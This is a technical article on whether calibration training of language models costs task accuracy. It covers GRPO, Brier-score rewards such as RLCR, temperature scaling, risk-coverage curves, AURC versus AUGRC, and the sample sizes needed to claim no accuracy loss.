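# Does training language models to be calibrated cost task accuracy?

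## Calibration, abstention and the kinds of accuracy that can be lost

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model abstains when it declines to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Both calibration and abstention matter when people or software decide which answers to trust. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that a filter that sorts answers by confidence lets confidently wrong answers through.

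Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be calibrated. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a calibration term to the training reward and measured 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The same model trained on correctness alone reached 63.0%. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried the same method with another model on science questions and measured 65.8%, compared with 74.5% when training on correctness alone. If a model is allowed to abstain, its accuracy can also drop simply because it answers fewer questions.

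### Post-training and GRPO

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on selected examples of good answers. Preference tuning trains the model towards answers that people preferred over alternatives. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts problems, a program compares each attempt with the known solution, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, this is called accuracy-only training, and experiments on calibration usually use it as the baseline.

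Most of those experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as comparing multiple answers to a single question. Each answer *i* in a group receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and GRPO turns it into an "advantage":

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *m*) / σ

where *m* is the mean reward in the group and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are right. Then *m* is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the update makes the two right answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts the share of such silent groups at 44% for groups of eight.

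All six wrong answers get the same −0.58, whether the model sounded confident or hedged, and an "I don't know" would get −0.58 too. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an average reward of 0.05, while abstaining has a reward of 0, so accuracy-only training favours guessing.

### Reading and scoring confidence

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. Some use stated confidence, a probability that the model writes with its answer. Others use token probabilities, as Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) do in *Know When You're Wrong* when they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compare the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Researchers can also sample many answers and count how often the same one recurs. These measures can disagree within a single model, so a finding about one need not hold for the others.

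Three scores recur. Expected calibration error (ECE), in the form that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used, sorts *n* answers into bins *B* by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (|*B*| / *n*) · |accuracy(*B*) − confidence(*B*)|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Assigning confidence at random would give an expected AUROC of 0.5.

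Take ten questions and three models that give identical answers, six right and four wrong. They differ only in confidence.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| C | 100% on the six right answers, 90% on the four wrong ones | 0.36 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

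Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Model C is badly overconfident, yet discarding its answers below 95% confidence removes every error. The Brier score penalizes both miscalibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is why Model B does best on it.

The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating *q* gives an expected score of 0.6(1 − *q*)² + 0.4*q*², which is smallest at *q* = 0.6. This makes the score usable as a training reward. ECE is easier to minimize, since a model can reach zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as A does.

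### Why accuracy-only training tends to produce overconfidence

By at least one measure, language models start out well calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled repeated answers, grouped them by meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step first were not reliably well calibrated. The researchers propose that pretraining penalises miscalibration. If a model gives 70% probability to answers that are right 60% of the time, it can lower its loss by moving some of that probability to other answers, and long training tends to find such easy improvements.

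A correctness reward exerts no such pressure. Suppose the evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and its rival 40%. A model that picks the first answer with probability *s* earns 0.6*s* + 0.4(1 − *s*) on average, which is highest at *s* = 1. The model ends up always giving an answer that is right 60% of the time, and estimating its confidence by repeated sampling would give 100%. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers a general proof that the optimal policy puts all probability on a single response, though the proof shows only that such a policy is among the best, because any mixture of correct responses scores equally well. In the paper's training run, confidence did move in the predicted direction, with GRPO raising the average for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on competition mathematics.

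The accuracy-only reward does not depend on stated confidence. On HotpotQA, the accuracy-only model of Damani and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.50, and its ECE, Brier score and error rate were all 0.37. Those three figures coincide when a model gives close to 100% confidence for every answer. But the base model's ECE was worse, at 0.53, because it was right much less often. The better evidence of harm to calibration comes from six datasets outside the training domain, where accuracy barely moved (53.3% to 53.9%) while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

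The same confusion between better confidence and better accuracy can creep into other comparisons. Xie and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same tasks by different methods:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

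GRPO lowered ECE slightly because accuracy rose towards the model's inflated confidence, but AUROC did not change. Supervised fine-tuning improved the confidence estimates themselves, which fits the theory that it pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training data.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher, is another source of overconfidence. In the variants that Zhang and colleagues studied, the teacher is the same model given extra help, such as a worked solution. The teacher therefore has good reason to be confident, but the student learns to sound equally confident without having seen the solution. Average stated confidence rose as high as 0.996. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation makes overconfidence worse, but their figures are less clear, because the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons as accuracy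 rose more than confidence.

A training method's effect on confidence can also change over the course of the reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one instruction-tuned model by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, and measured confidence from token probabilities at different points in the reasoning. Before any reasoning, the reinforcement-learning model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an AUROC of 0.32 against 0.64 for the distilled model. Once the reasoning was complete, the order reversed. Keeping only the most confident tenth of sampled solutions before taking a majority vote raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered that of the other two. A model trained for accuracy may therefore still have a usable confidence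 signal, depending on where in the reasoning it is measured.

GRPO can also undermine calibration training because it divides by σ, the standard deviation of rewards within a group of sampled answers. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to predict the outcomes of gene-perturbation experiments, using a proper scoring rule as the reward. Standard GRPO produced an ECE of 0.29, and removing the division by σ reduced it to 0.04 with almost no change in accuracy. The division harms calibration because σ depends on the outcome. When most of the model's predictions are above 50%, rewards vary more in cases where the event doesn't happen, and dividing by the larger σ shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the distortion can also flatten probabilities or shift them between outcomes. A calibration run may therefore fail more because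 of this division than because of the reward.

### What "accuracy fell" can mean

The clearest loss is in full-coverage accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right when it must answer all of them.

Overall accuracy counts an abstention as not correct, so it can also fall because a model declines questions it would have got right. In the ten-question example, the model can answer six correctly. If it learns to decline four questions, including one of those six, it answers six and gets five right. Its overall accuracy drops from 60% to 50%, while its selective accuracy (the share of answered questions that are correct) rises to 83%. It would still score 60% if it had to answer everything. If training instead left the model answering all ten questions and getting five right, its overall accuracy would also be 50%, but it would have become worse at the task. Distinguishing the two cases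 requires the coverage, meaning the share of questions answered, and preferably a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate at every level of coverage.

Accuracy can also drop on tasks outside the training domain while holding steady inside it. In the mathematics experiments of Damani and colleagues, one version of the calibrated model was first briefly trained, by supervised fine-tuning, on written analyses of uncertainty. It scored 72.2% on mathematics and 43.8% on other subjects, compared with 72.9% and 52.5% for accuracy-only training. The version without this fine-tuning scored 50.9% on other subjects, so most of the loss seems to come from the fine-tuning rather than the calibration reward. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuning can lower accuracy even without a calibration reward. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the original solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems,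 cut its accuracy on them from 92.5% to 83.1%, whereas fine-tuning on correct solutions in the model's own words raised it to 94.6%. When a study changes both the reward and the training text, it is therefore easy to attribute a loss of accuracy to the wrong change.

Finally, a model that reasons about its uncertainty writes more, a drawback that accuracy does not measure. On HotpotQA, the calibrated model of Damani and colleagues used 249 tokens per answer, while the model trained only for accuracy used 92. When told to skip the uncertainty analysis, the calibrated model used 113 tokens and its accuracy was almost unchanged at 61.7%, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

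### Rescaling confidence after training

Any calibration method that reduces accuracy should be compared with temperature scaling, which changes no answers. Temperature scaling divides the raw scores behind a finished model's probabilities by a single number, the temperature. With two options at 90% and 10%, a temperature of 2 turns them into 75% and 25%. The most likely option stays the same, so accuracy cannot change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this guarantee. Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%. (Language models also have a temperature setting for generating text, which does affect which answer comes out. Here the answer is already fixed and only its confidence changes.) Stated confidence can be corrected in a similar way. If answers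 marked 95% are right 70% of the time, we can relabel them 70%. Any mapping that preserves the order of the confidences will work.

Such a map would completely repair model C in the toy example by changing 90% to zero. It would not help model A, because relabelling cannot separate answers that share the same confidence. On HotpotQA, calibration training lowered the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Attaching 63% to every answer of the accuracy-only model gives a Brier score of 0.23 and an ECE of zero, so rescaling could have produced most of the improvement without calibration training. But a constant confidence cannot rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, which the calibrated model did with an AUROC of 0.69.

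Rescaling also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions to come. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that rescaling rarely transfers, because a reasoning model's stated confidence depends more on how readily it commits to an answer than on how likely the answer is to be right. The model's internal activations contain better information. On factual questions, a simple linear probe reading them had an ECE 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence.

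A stronger alternative is a separate classifier trained to judge finished answers, which can improve the ranking without changing any answers. The one that Damani and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.66 on HotpotQA, close to the calibrated model's 0.69. On unfamiliar datasets its AUROC was 0.58, against 0.68 for the calibrated model, and it requires running a second large model. The benefit of calibration training in that experiment was therefore mainly on unfamiliar datasets, and it came with a 0.9-point loss of accuracy on HotpotQA and 157 extra tokens per answer.

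## How to measure the trade-off: risk-coverage curves, selective accuracy and fixed abstention rates

Selective prediction is the study of systems that may decline to answer. It began with machines for recognising characters and other patterns, which could reject an input instead of guessing. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when such a machine should reject an input, based on the penalties for errors and rejections. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the machine should answer whenever its chance of being wrong is below 20%.

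Those costs are often hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of deciding when an autopilot should disengage. The alternative is to leave the costs open and report two quantities, coverage and risk, which El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined for any classifier that can abstain. For a test set of *n* questions they are:

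coverage = Σ *g*ᵢ / *n*

risk = Σ *e*ᵢ*g*ᵢ / Σ *g*ᵢ

Here *g*ᵢ is 1 if the system answers question *i* and 0 if it abstains, and *e*ᵢ is 1 if its answer is wrong. Selective accuracy is one minus risk. At 100% coverage, risk is the ordinary error rate. Lowering coverage usually lowers risk, but El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that for linear classifiers there are unfavourable cases in which the only way to guarantee zero errors is to reject every input, even though a perfect classifier exists.

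Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the idea to neural networks that had already been trained. Their system answers when its confidence is above a threshold, and moving the threshold traces out the risk-coverage curve. The curve depends on how confidence ranks the answers, so two models with the same answers in the same order of confidence have the same curve, even if one is calibrated and the other is very overconfident. A better ranking can greatly reduce the error rate. In their experiments with one image classifier, ranking answers by the network's highest output score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while ranking them by how much the output varied with random parts of the network disabled gave more than 20%.

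### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve for a language model, record an answer and a confidence for every question, grade the answers, and sort them from most to least confident. Then go down the list. After *k* answers, coverage is *k*/*n* and risk is the number of errors so far divided by *k*. Here is the calculation for ten questions, of which the model (call it D) gets six right:

| Position | Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
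|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 94% | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 90% | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 86% | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 81% | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 75% | right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 66% | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 8 | 58% | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 45% | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 10 | 30% | wrong | 100% | 40% |

At 80% coverage, the model answers eight questions and gets six right, so its selective accuracy is 75%. Its coverage at 10% risk, meaning the largest coverage at which no more than 10% of its answers are wrong, is 30%. Risk can fall as coverage increases. With a risk limit of 20%, the largest coverage within the limit is 60%, even though the risk at 40% coverage is over it.

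Three right answers in a row are weak evidence that the true risk is below 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv deal with this by choosing the threshold on held-out labelled data and calculating an upper limit on the true risk. If *k* of *m* accepted answers are wrong, the limit is the value of *b* that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ(1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

where δ is the acceptable chance that the limit is too low. With no errors this reduces to (1 − *b*)ᵐ = δ. For δ = 5%, three error-free answers only rule out a risk above 63%, and it takes 29 to rule out a risk above 10%. Their algorithm finds the threshold by binary search and divides δ among the thresholds it tries, since each one is another chance to be lucky. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they could guarantee 1% risk with 99.9% probability while still classifying 78% of the images. The network's error rate on the full set was about 6.5%.

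Calibration lets a user predict risk without labels. A calibrated model's expected risk is one minus its average confidence over the answers it gives. Model D's eight most confident answers have an average confidence of 81%, which would imply a risk of 19%, but the actual risk is 25%. A user who set the threshold from the stated confidences would therefore get more errors than expected. Setting it from labelled data would avoid this problem.

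### Why single scores mislead

Experiments on abstention often report one number, which can hide the trade-off between how many questions a model answers and how accurate those answers are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* with two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right.

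| Score | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Overall accuracy minus wrong answers | 4.9 | 64 |
| Selective accuracy | 99% | 90% |

The first model does better on two of the scores and worse on the other two. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace the disagreement to how each score counts abstentions. An abstention counts as a wrong answer in overall accuracy, as a right answer in the share of wrong answers, and as halfway between the two when that share is subtracted from overall accuracy. Selective accuracy ignores abstentions, so a model can raise it by answering very few questions. A model can also reduce its share of wrong answers by withholding answers at random.

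We could choose between the two models by assigning a value to each outcome, as Chow did. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, the second model is better when λ is below about 8.4. But this compares the models only at the coverage each happens to have. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues note, the second model might also be 99% accurate if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

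The same reversal happens with real models. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions on which, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally get as many right and as few wrong as possible. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that the company's older model o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy on SimpleQA than its gpt-5-thinking-mini, but gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

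AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions across many subjects, provides more recent examples. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark to penalise wrong guesses as well as reward right answers. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. In March 2026, it put Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56% accuracy with a net score of 16, and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 55% with a net score of 33. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from 40% to 22%, while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version launched in October 2026, also include models from different companies where the more accurate model has the lower net score.

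| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, as a share of right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 40% | 4% | 58% |
| AA-Omniscience | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 71% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
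| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 36% | 93% |

(The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon come from its net score of 54 and its "hallucination rate" of 11%. Artificial Analysis defines that rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues divide by all questions. "Neither" includes partial answers on AA-Omniscience.)

In every pair, the model with higher accuracy also gives more wrong answers. The companies have not disclosed how they trained these models, and the two models in a pair may differ in much more than their willingness to abstain. The pairs show how the choice of score changes the ranking, but they are not evidence that training for calibration or abstention caused the differences.

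### Comparing models at matched coverage

The scores rank two models the same way when both answer the same share of questions, which is their coverage. Overall accuracy is coverage times selective accuracy, so at equal coverage the model with higher selective accuracy also has higher overall accuracy, fewer wrong answers and a better net score. Comparisons should therefore match coverage whenever either model can abstain.

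If both models give a confidence with every answer, they are easy to match by setting each threshold so that both answer, say, 80% of the questions. A model that has learned to write "I don't know" usually has just one coverage (the share of questions it answers), fixed by training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare such a model with an ordinary model plus a confidence filter, which they adjust until both have the same coverage. On a graph, this compares the abstaining model's single point with the point on the filtered model's curve directly above or below it.

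Published results often omit the confidences needed to compare models at equal coverage, but they can still put bounds on the comparison. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions and got 46% of those right. Suppose we filtered o4-mini's answers until it also answered 48% of the questions. A random filter would leave its selective accuracy at 24%, while a perfect one would keep all its right answers and raise selective accuracy to 50%. o4-mini could therefore match gpt-5-thinking-mini in principle, but the filter would have to remove 49 of every 75 wrong answers while losing only 2 of every 24 right ones.

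Comparing systems at the same coverage shows which one makes fewer errors, but not why. That system might have better answers, or it might be better at choosing which ones to withhold. Zhang, Wang and colleagues split risk into these two parts. Full-coverage accuracy helps to distinguish them.

### One number for the whole curve

A comparison at one coverage can depend on which coverage the researcher picks. The usual summary of the whole curve is the area under it:

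AURC = ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*

where *r*(*c*) is the risk at coverage *c*. Lower is better. For a finite test set, AURC is simply the average of the risks in the last column of the table, which is 0.189 for model D. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret it as the risk to expect if someone picks the coverage uniformly at random.

AURC puts a lot of weight on confident errors. A wrong answer at the top of the confidence ranking raises the risk at every coverage, especially at low coverage, where few other answers dilute it. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weights. If a fraction *G* of the answers have lower confidence than a given answer, an error there has weight −ln(1 − *G*). That is 0.69 for an answer in the middle of the ranking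 and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile. The paper, which also trains classifiers directly on AURC, proves that AURC calculated from a finite test set is in general a biased estimate of the true value, though the bias vanishes as the set grows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that these weights can reward a worse system. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, AURC favoured the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking because of a handful of confident errors out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. The same could easily happen to a language model when the reference answer is wrong or the grader makes a mistake.

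They propose multiplying the risk by the coverage before taking the area, so that it measures the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. The result is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve:

AUGRC = ∫₀¹ *c* · *r*(*c*) d*c*

In this measure an error has weight *G*, which is 0.5 in the middle of the ranking and 0.99 at the 99th percentile. Traub and colleagues show that the area depends only on accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

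AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)² / 2

The first term is the penalty for ranking wrong answers above right ones. The second term is what remains if the ranking is perfect, and it is above zero because a model that answers every question still gives its wrong answers. If confidence is random, AUROC is 0.5 and the formula reduces to (1 − acc)/2.

The measures can disagree, as in this example of four models answering ten questions. Model D is the one above. Model E is the same except that it gets the eighth question wrong.

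| Model | Positions of wrong answers | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4, 7, 9, 10 | 60% | 0.83 | 0.189 | 0.120 |
| E | 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.222 | 0.145 |
| F | 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.324 | 0.115 |
| G | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.256 | 0.170 |

Model E is worse than D because it gets one fewer answer right, with no gain elsewhere. Yet its AUROC is higher, because the lost answer had low confidence and now counts as a correctly ranked error. A rise in AUROC after calibration training can therefore come from a loss of accuracy. Both AURC and AUGRC penalise this change.

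Model F has higher accuracy and higher AUROC than G, but AURC ranks it behind G because F's most confident answer is wrong. Traub and colleagues describe this flaw in AURC. AUGRC ranks F ahead. Switching from AURC to AUGRC also changed the top three on five of the six datasets on which Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence.

I would not conclude that AURC is always wrong.

Someone who will act only on a model's most confident answers has good reason to care about model F's first error, and AUGRC gives little weight to results at low coverage. But a measure that can give a better score to the model with worse answers and a worse ranking is hard to defend for a general comparison of two training methods.

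### How much better ranking makes up for lost accuracy

The AUGRC formula gives an exchange rate between accuracy and AUROC. Take a model with 60% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70. Its AUGRC is 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.152. Now suppose calibration training reduces accuracy to 57%. To keep AUGRC at 0.152, the new AUROC must satisfy

(1 − AUROC) × 0.2451 + 0.0925 = 0.152

which gives 0.757. A three-point loss of accuracy therefore requires AUROC to rise by almost 0.06. The figure is similar across the middle of the range and larger for very accurate models:

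| Accuracy before and after | AUROC before | AUROC needed after |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 37% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 60% to 57% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 80% to 77% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 90% to 87% | 0.70 | 0.79 |

For small changes, AUROC must rise by (acc + AUROC − 2 · acc · AUROC) / (acc · (1 − acc)) hundredths to offset each percentage point of accuracy lost. Sometimes AUROC cannot rise enough. For example, if a model with 90% accuracy already has an AUROC of 0.97, even a perfect ranking cannot offset a three-point loss of accuracy.

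In the HotpotQA experiment of Damani and colleagues, calibration training improved AUGRC from 0.185 to 0.145 despite a small loss of accuracy. The accuracy-only model with a separate classifier did almost as well, at 0.148. Raising AUROC from 0.50 to 0.52 would have been enough to offset the calibrated model's accuracy loss. The 8.7-point accuracy loss that Zhang, Peng and colleagues measured on science questions is much harder to offset. If the accuracy-only model there also started at an AUROC of 0.50, the calibrated one would need 0.69 to match its AUGRC.

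The model that lost three points of accuracy breaks even only on average across all levels of coverage. When it has to answer every question, it still gives three more wrong answers per hundred, and it makes up for them only when it can abstain.

### When to fix the abstention rate

A fixed abstention rate is the better measure when the application determines how many answers a model can withhold. If a company has enough staff to handle 20% of its customers' questions, it needs to know the model's accuracy on the other 80%. Performance at 30% coverage is irrelevant, and including it in the area under the risk-coverage curve could favour the wrong model. Traub and colleagues also recommend using a fixed point on the curve to tell people the risk of relying on an accepted answer, and suggest using the area under part of the curve when only some range of coverage matters.

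An application can instead limit the risk and maximize coverage. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls this the bounded-improvement problem, and calls the version with a fixed coverage the bounded-abstention problem. Franc and colleagues proved that the best strategy for both problems, and under Chow's costs, is to answer when the chance of error is below some threshold. On real test sets, accuracy at a fixed abstention rate is usually steadier than coverage at a fixed risk limit. Model D, for example, can answer 60% of the questions with a risk limit of 24% and 80% with a limit of 25%. Accuracy at a fixed abstention rate is also defined for a weak model that cannot meet the risk limit at any coverage.

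Researchers should choose the abstention rate before seeing the results, because two models' risk-coverage curves often cross. When they do, either model can look better depending on the rate chosen.

Ties cause a further problem, because a language model may output the same confidence for many answers and a threshold must accept or reject them all together. Suppose a model outputs 90% for six answers, four of them right, and 60% for another four, two of them right. A threshold can produce a coverage of 60% or 100%, but not 40%. If a program sorts the answers by confidence and takes the first four, the selective accuracy it reports depends on the order of the tied answers in the file. It is 100% if the right answers come first and 50% if the wrong ones do.

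In this case, Franc and colleagues' optimal strategy accepts answers at the threshold at random, with whatever probability gives the desired coverage. In the example, this gives an expected selective accuracy of 67% at 40% coverage. Researchers can calculate this value directly, or compare models only at coverages that a threshold can reach. The accuracy-only model on HotpotQA is an extreme case because it gave close to 100% confidence for almost every answer. If all its confidences were exactly equal, its expected selective accuracy would be 63% at every coverage, and any higher figure would be due to the order in which the tied answers happened to be sorted.

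Breaking ties in stated confidence with token probabilities gives a smoother curve but adds information that the stated confidence did not contain. A fair comparison uses the same tie-breaker for both models.

### What a claim of "no loss" requires

Suppose a calibrated model and its baseline both score about 40% on a test of 30 questions. That is the size of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that Artificial Analysis lists among its benchmarks. The standard error of each score is

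√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089

or about 9 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 22% to 58%. Sampling several answers to each problem reduces the noise from the model's random choices, but there are still only 30 problems to represent all the others it might face.

On a test this small, finding no significant difference means very little. If the two models differ on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of the gap between them is about 8 points, and the test would miss a true loss of 10 points about three times in four. To claim no loss, researchers need to state beforehand the largest loss they would consider negligible, such as one point, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the loss lies below that margin.

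Both models should answer the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong then cancel out, and the noise comes only from those where one is right and the other wrong. If those make up a fraction *d* of the test, an 80% chance of detecting a loss of size *L* at the usual 5% significance level requires about

*n* = 7.85 · *d* / *L*²

questions. For a one-point loss, *L* is 0.01:

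| Design | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions for each model, about 40% accuracy | 37,500 per model |
| Same questions, one model right and the other wrong on 20% | 15,700 |
| Same questions, one model right and the other wrong on 10% | 7,850 |
| Same questions, one model right and the other wrong on 5% | 3,900 |

The same numbers apply to showing that a loss is below one point when there is no loss. The three test sets that Zhang, Wang and colleagues use contain 3,610, 9,011 and 11,313 questions. With 10% disagreement, the two larger sets are big enough to detect a one-point loss in full-coverage accuracy, but the smallest is big enough to reliably detect only a loss of about 1.5 points. Abstention reduces the sample further. At 20% coverage, the smallest set leaves about 720 answers, and a risk of 30% then has a standard error of 1.7 points.

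A paired comparison also needs a rule for invalid answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues keep only the questions that every method answers validly, because an invalid answer has no meaningful confidence. They found that most invalid answers came from the models without further training, so counting them as errors would have made their own method look better. Excluding these questions is reasonable when comparing abstention, but it would hide a real loss of accuracy if calibration training made a model produce more invalid answers. A study of accuracy should therefore report the invalid answers too.

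More questions cannot make up for too few training runs, because reinforcement learning with a different random seed produces a different model. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between one calibrated run and one baseline run has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, however many questions the test contains. Detecting a one-point loss with the same reliability as before would take about 16 runs of each method, or four if the standard deviation between runs were half a point.

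Traub and colleagues partly meet this standard. They averaged most of their results over five training runs, drew 500 random resamples of each test set, and corrected their significance tests for the number of comparisons. This shows that their rankings do not depend much on which test cases were included. It is weaker evidence that new training runs would give the same rankings, because they averaged over the runs before testing for differences. For a claim about a training method, the resampling should cover both runs and questions, and keep the two models' answers to each question together.

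## A Brier-score reward that left accuracy nearly unchanged

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes an answer followed by a stated confidence *q*, and receives the reward

*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the accuracy-only reward, and the second subtracts the Brier score.

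| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if the answer has a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under RLCR, a wrong answer never earns more than a right one, whatever the stated confidence. RLCR also has no special reward for abstaining. An "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, so the accuracies below are calculated over all questions.

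### Why the likeliest answer pays best

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, stating confidence *q* lowers the expected reward by (*q* − *p*)². The model therefore does best by stating *q* = *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, a model that states *q* = *p* gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, the expected reward is 0.36 for a 60% answer and 0.16 for a 40% answer. A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, but its reward would be 0.

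Damani and colleagues prove a similar result for any bounded proper scoring rule, as long as the correctness term has enough weight. For the Brier score, that weight must be at least 1. They use exactly 1, so a heavier Brier term could give the model an incentive to answer wrongly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that this reward is also twice the average score in a selective prediction task. In that task, a system answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold *t*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It gains 1 − *t* for a right answer and loses *t* for a wrong one.

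The theorem describes the best response to a single question, given each possible answer's chance of being right. It does not guarantee that training will find that response. On their project page, Damani and colleagues list "Calibration comes at no cost to accuracy" among the things they prove, but their proof covers only the best response to each question.

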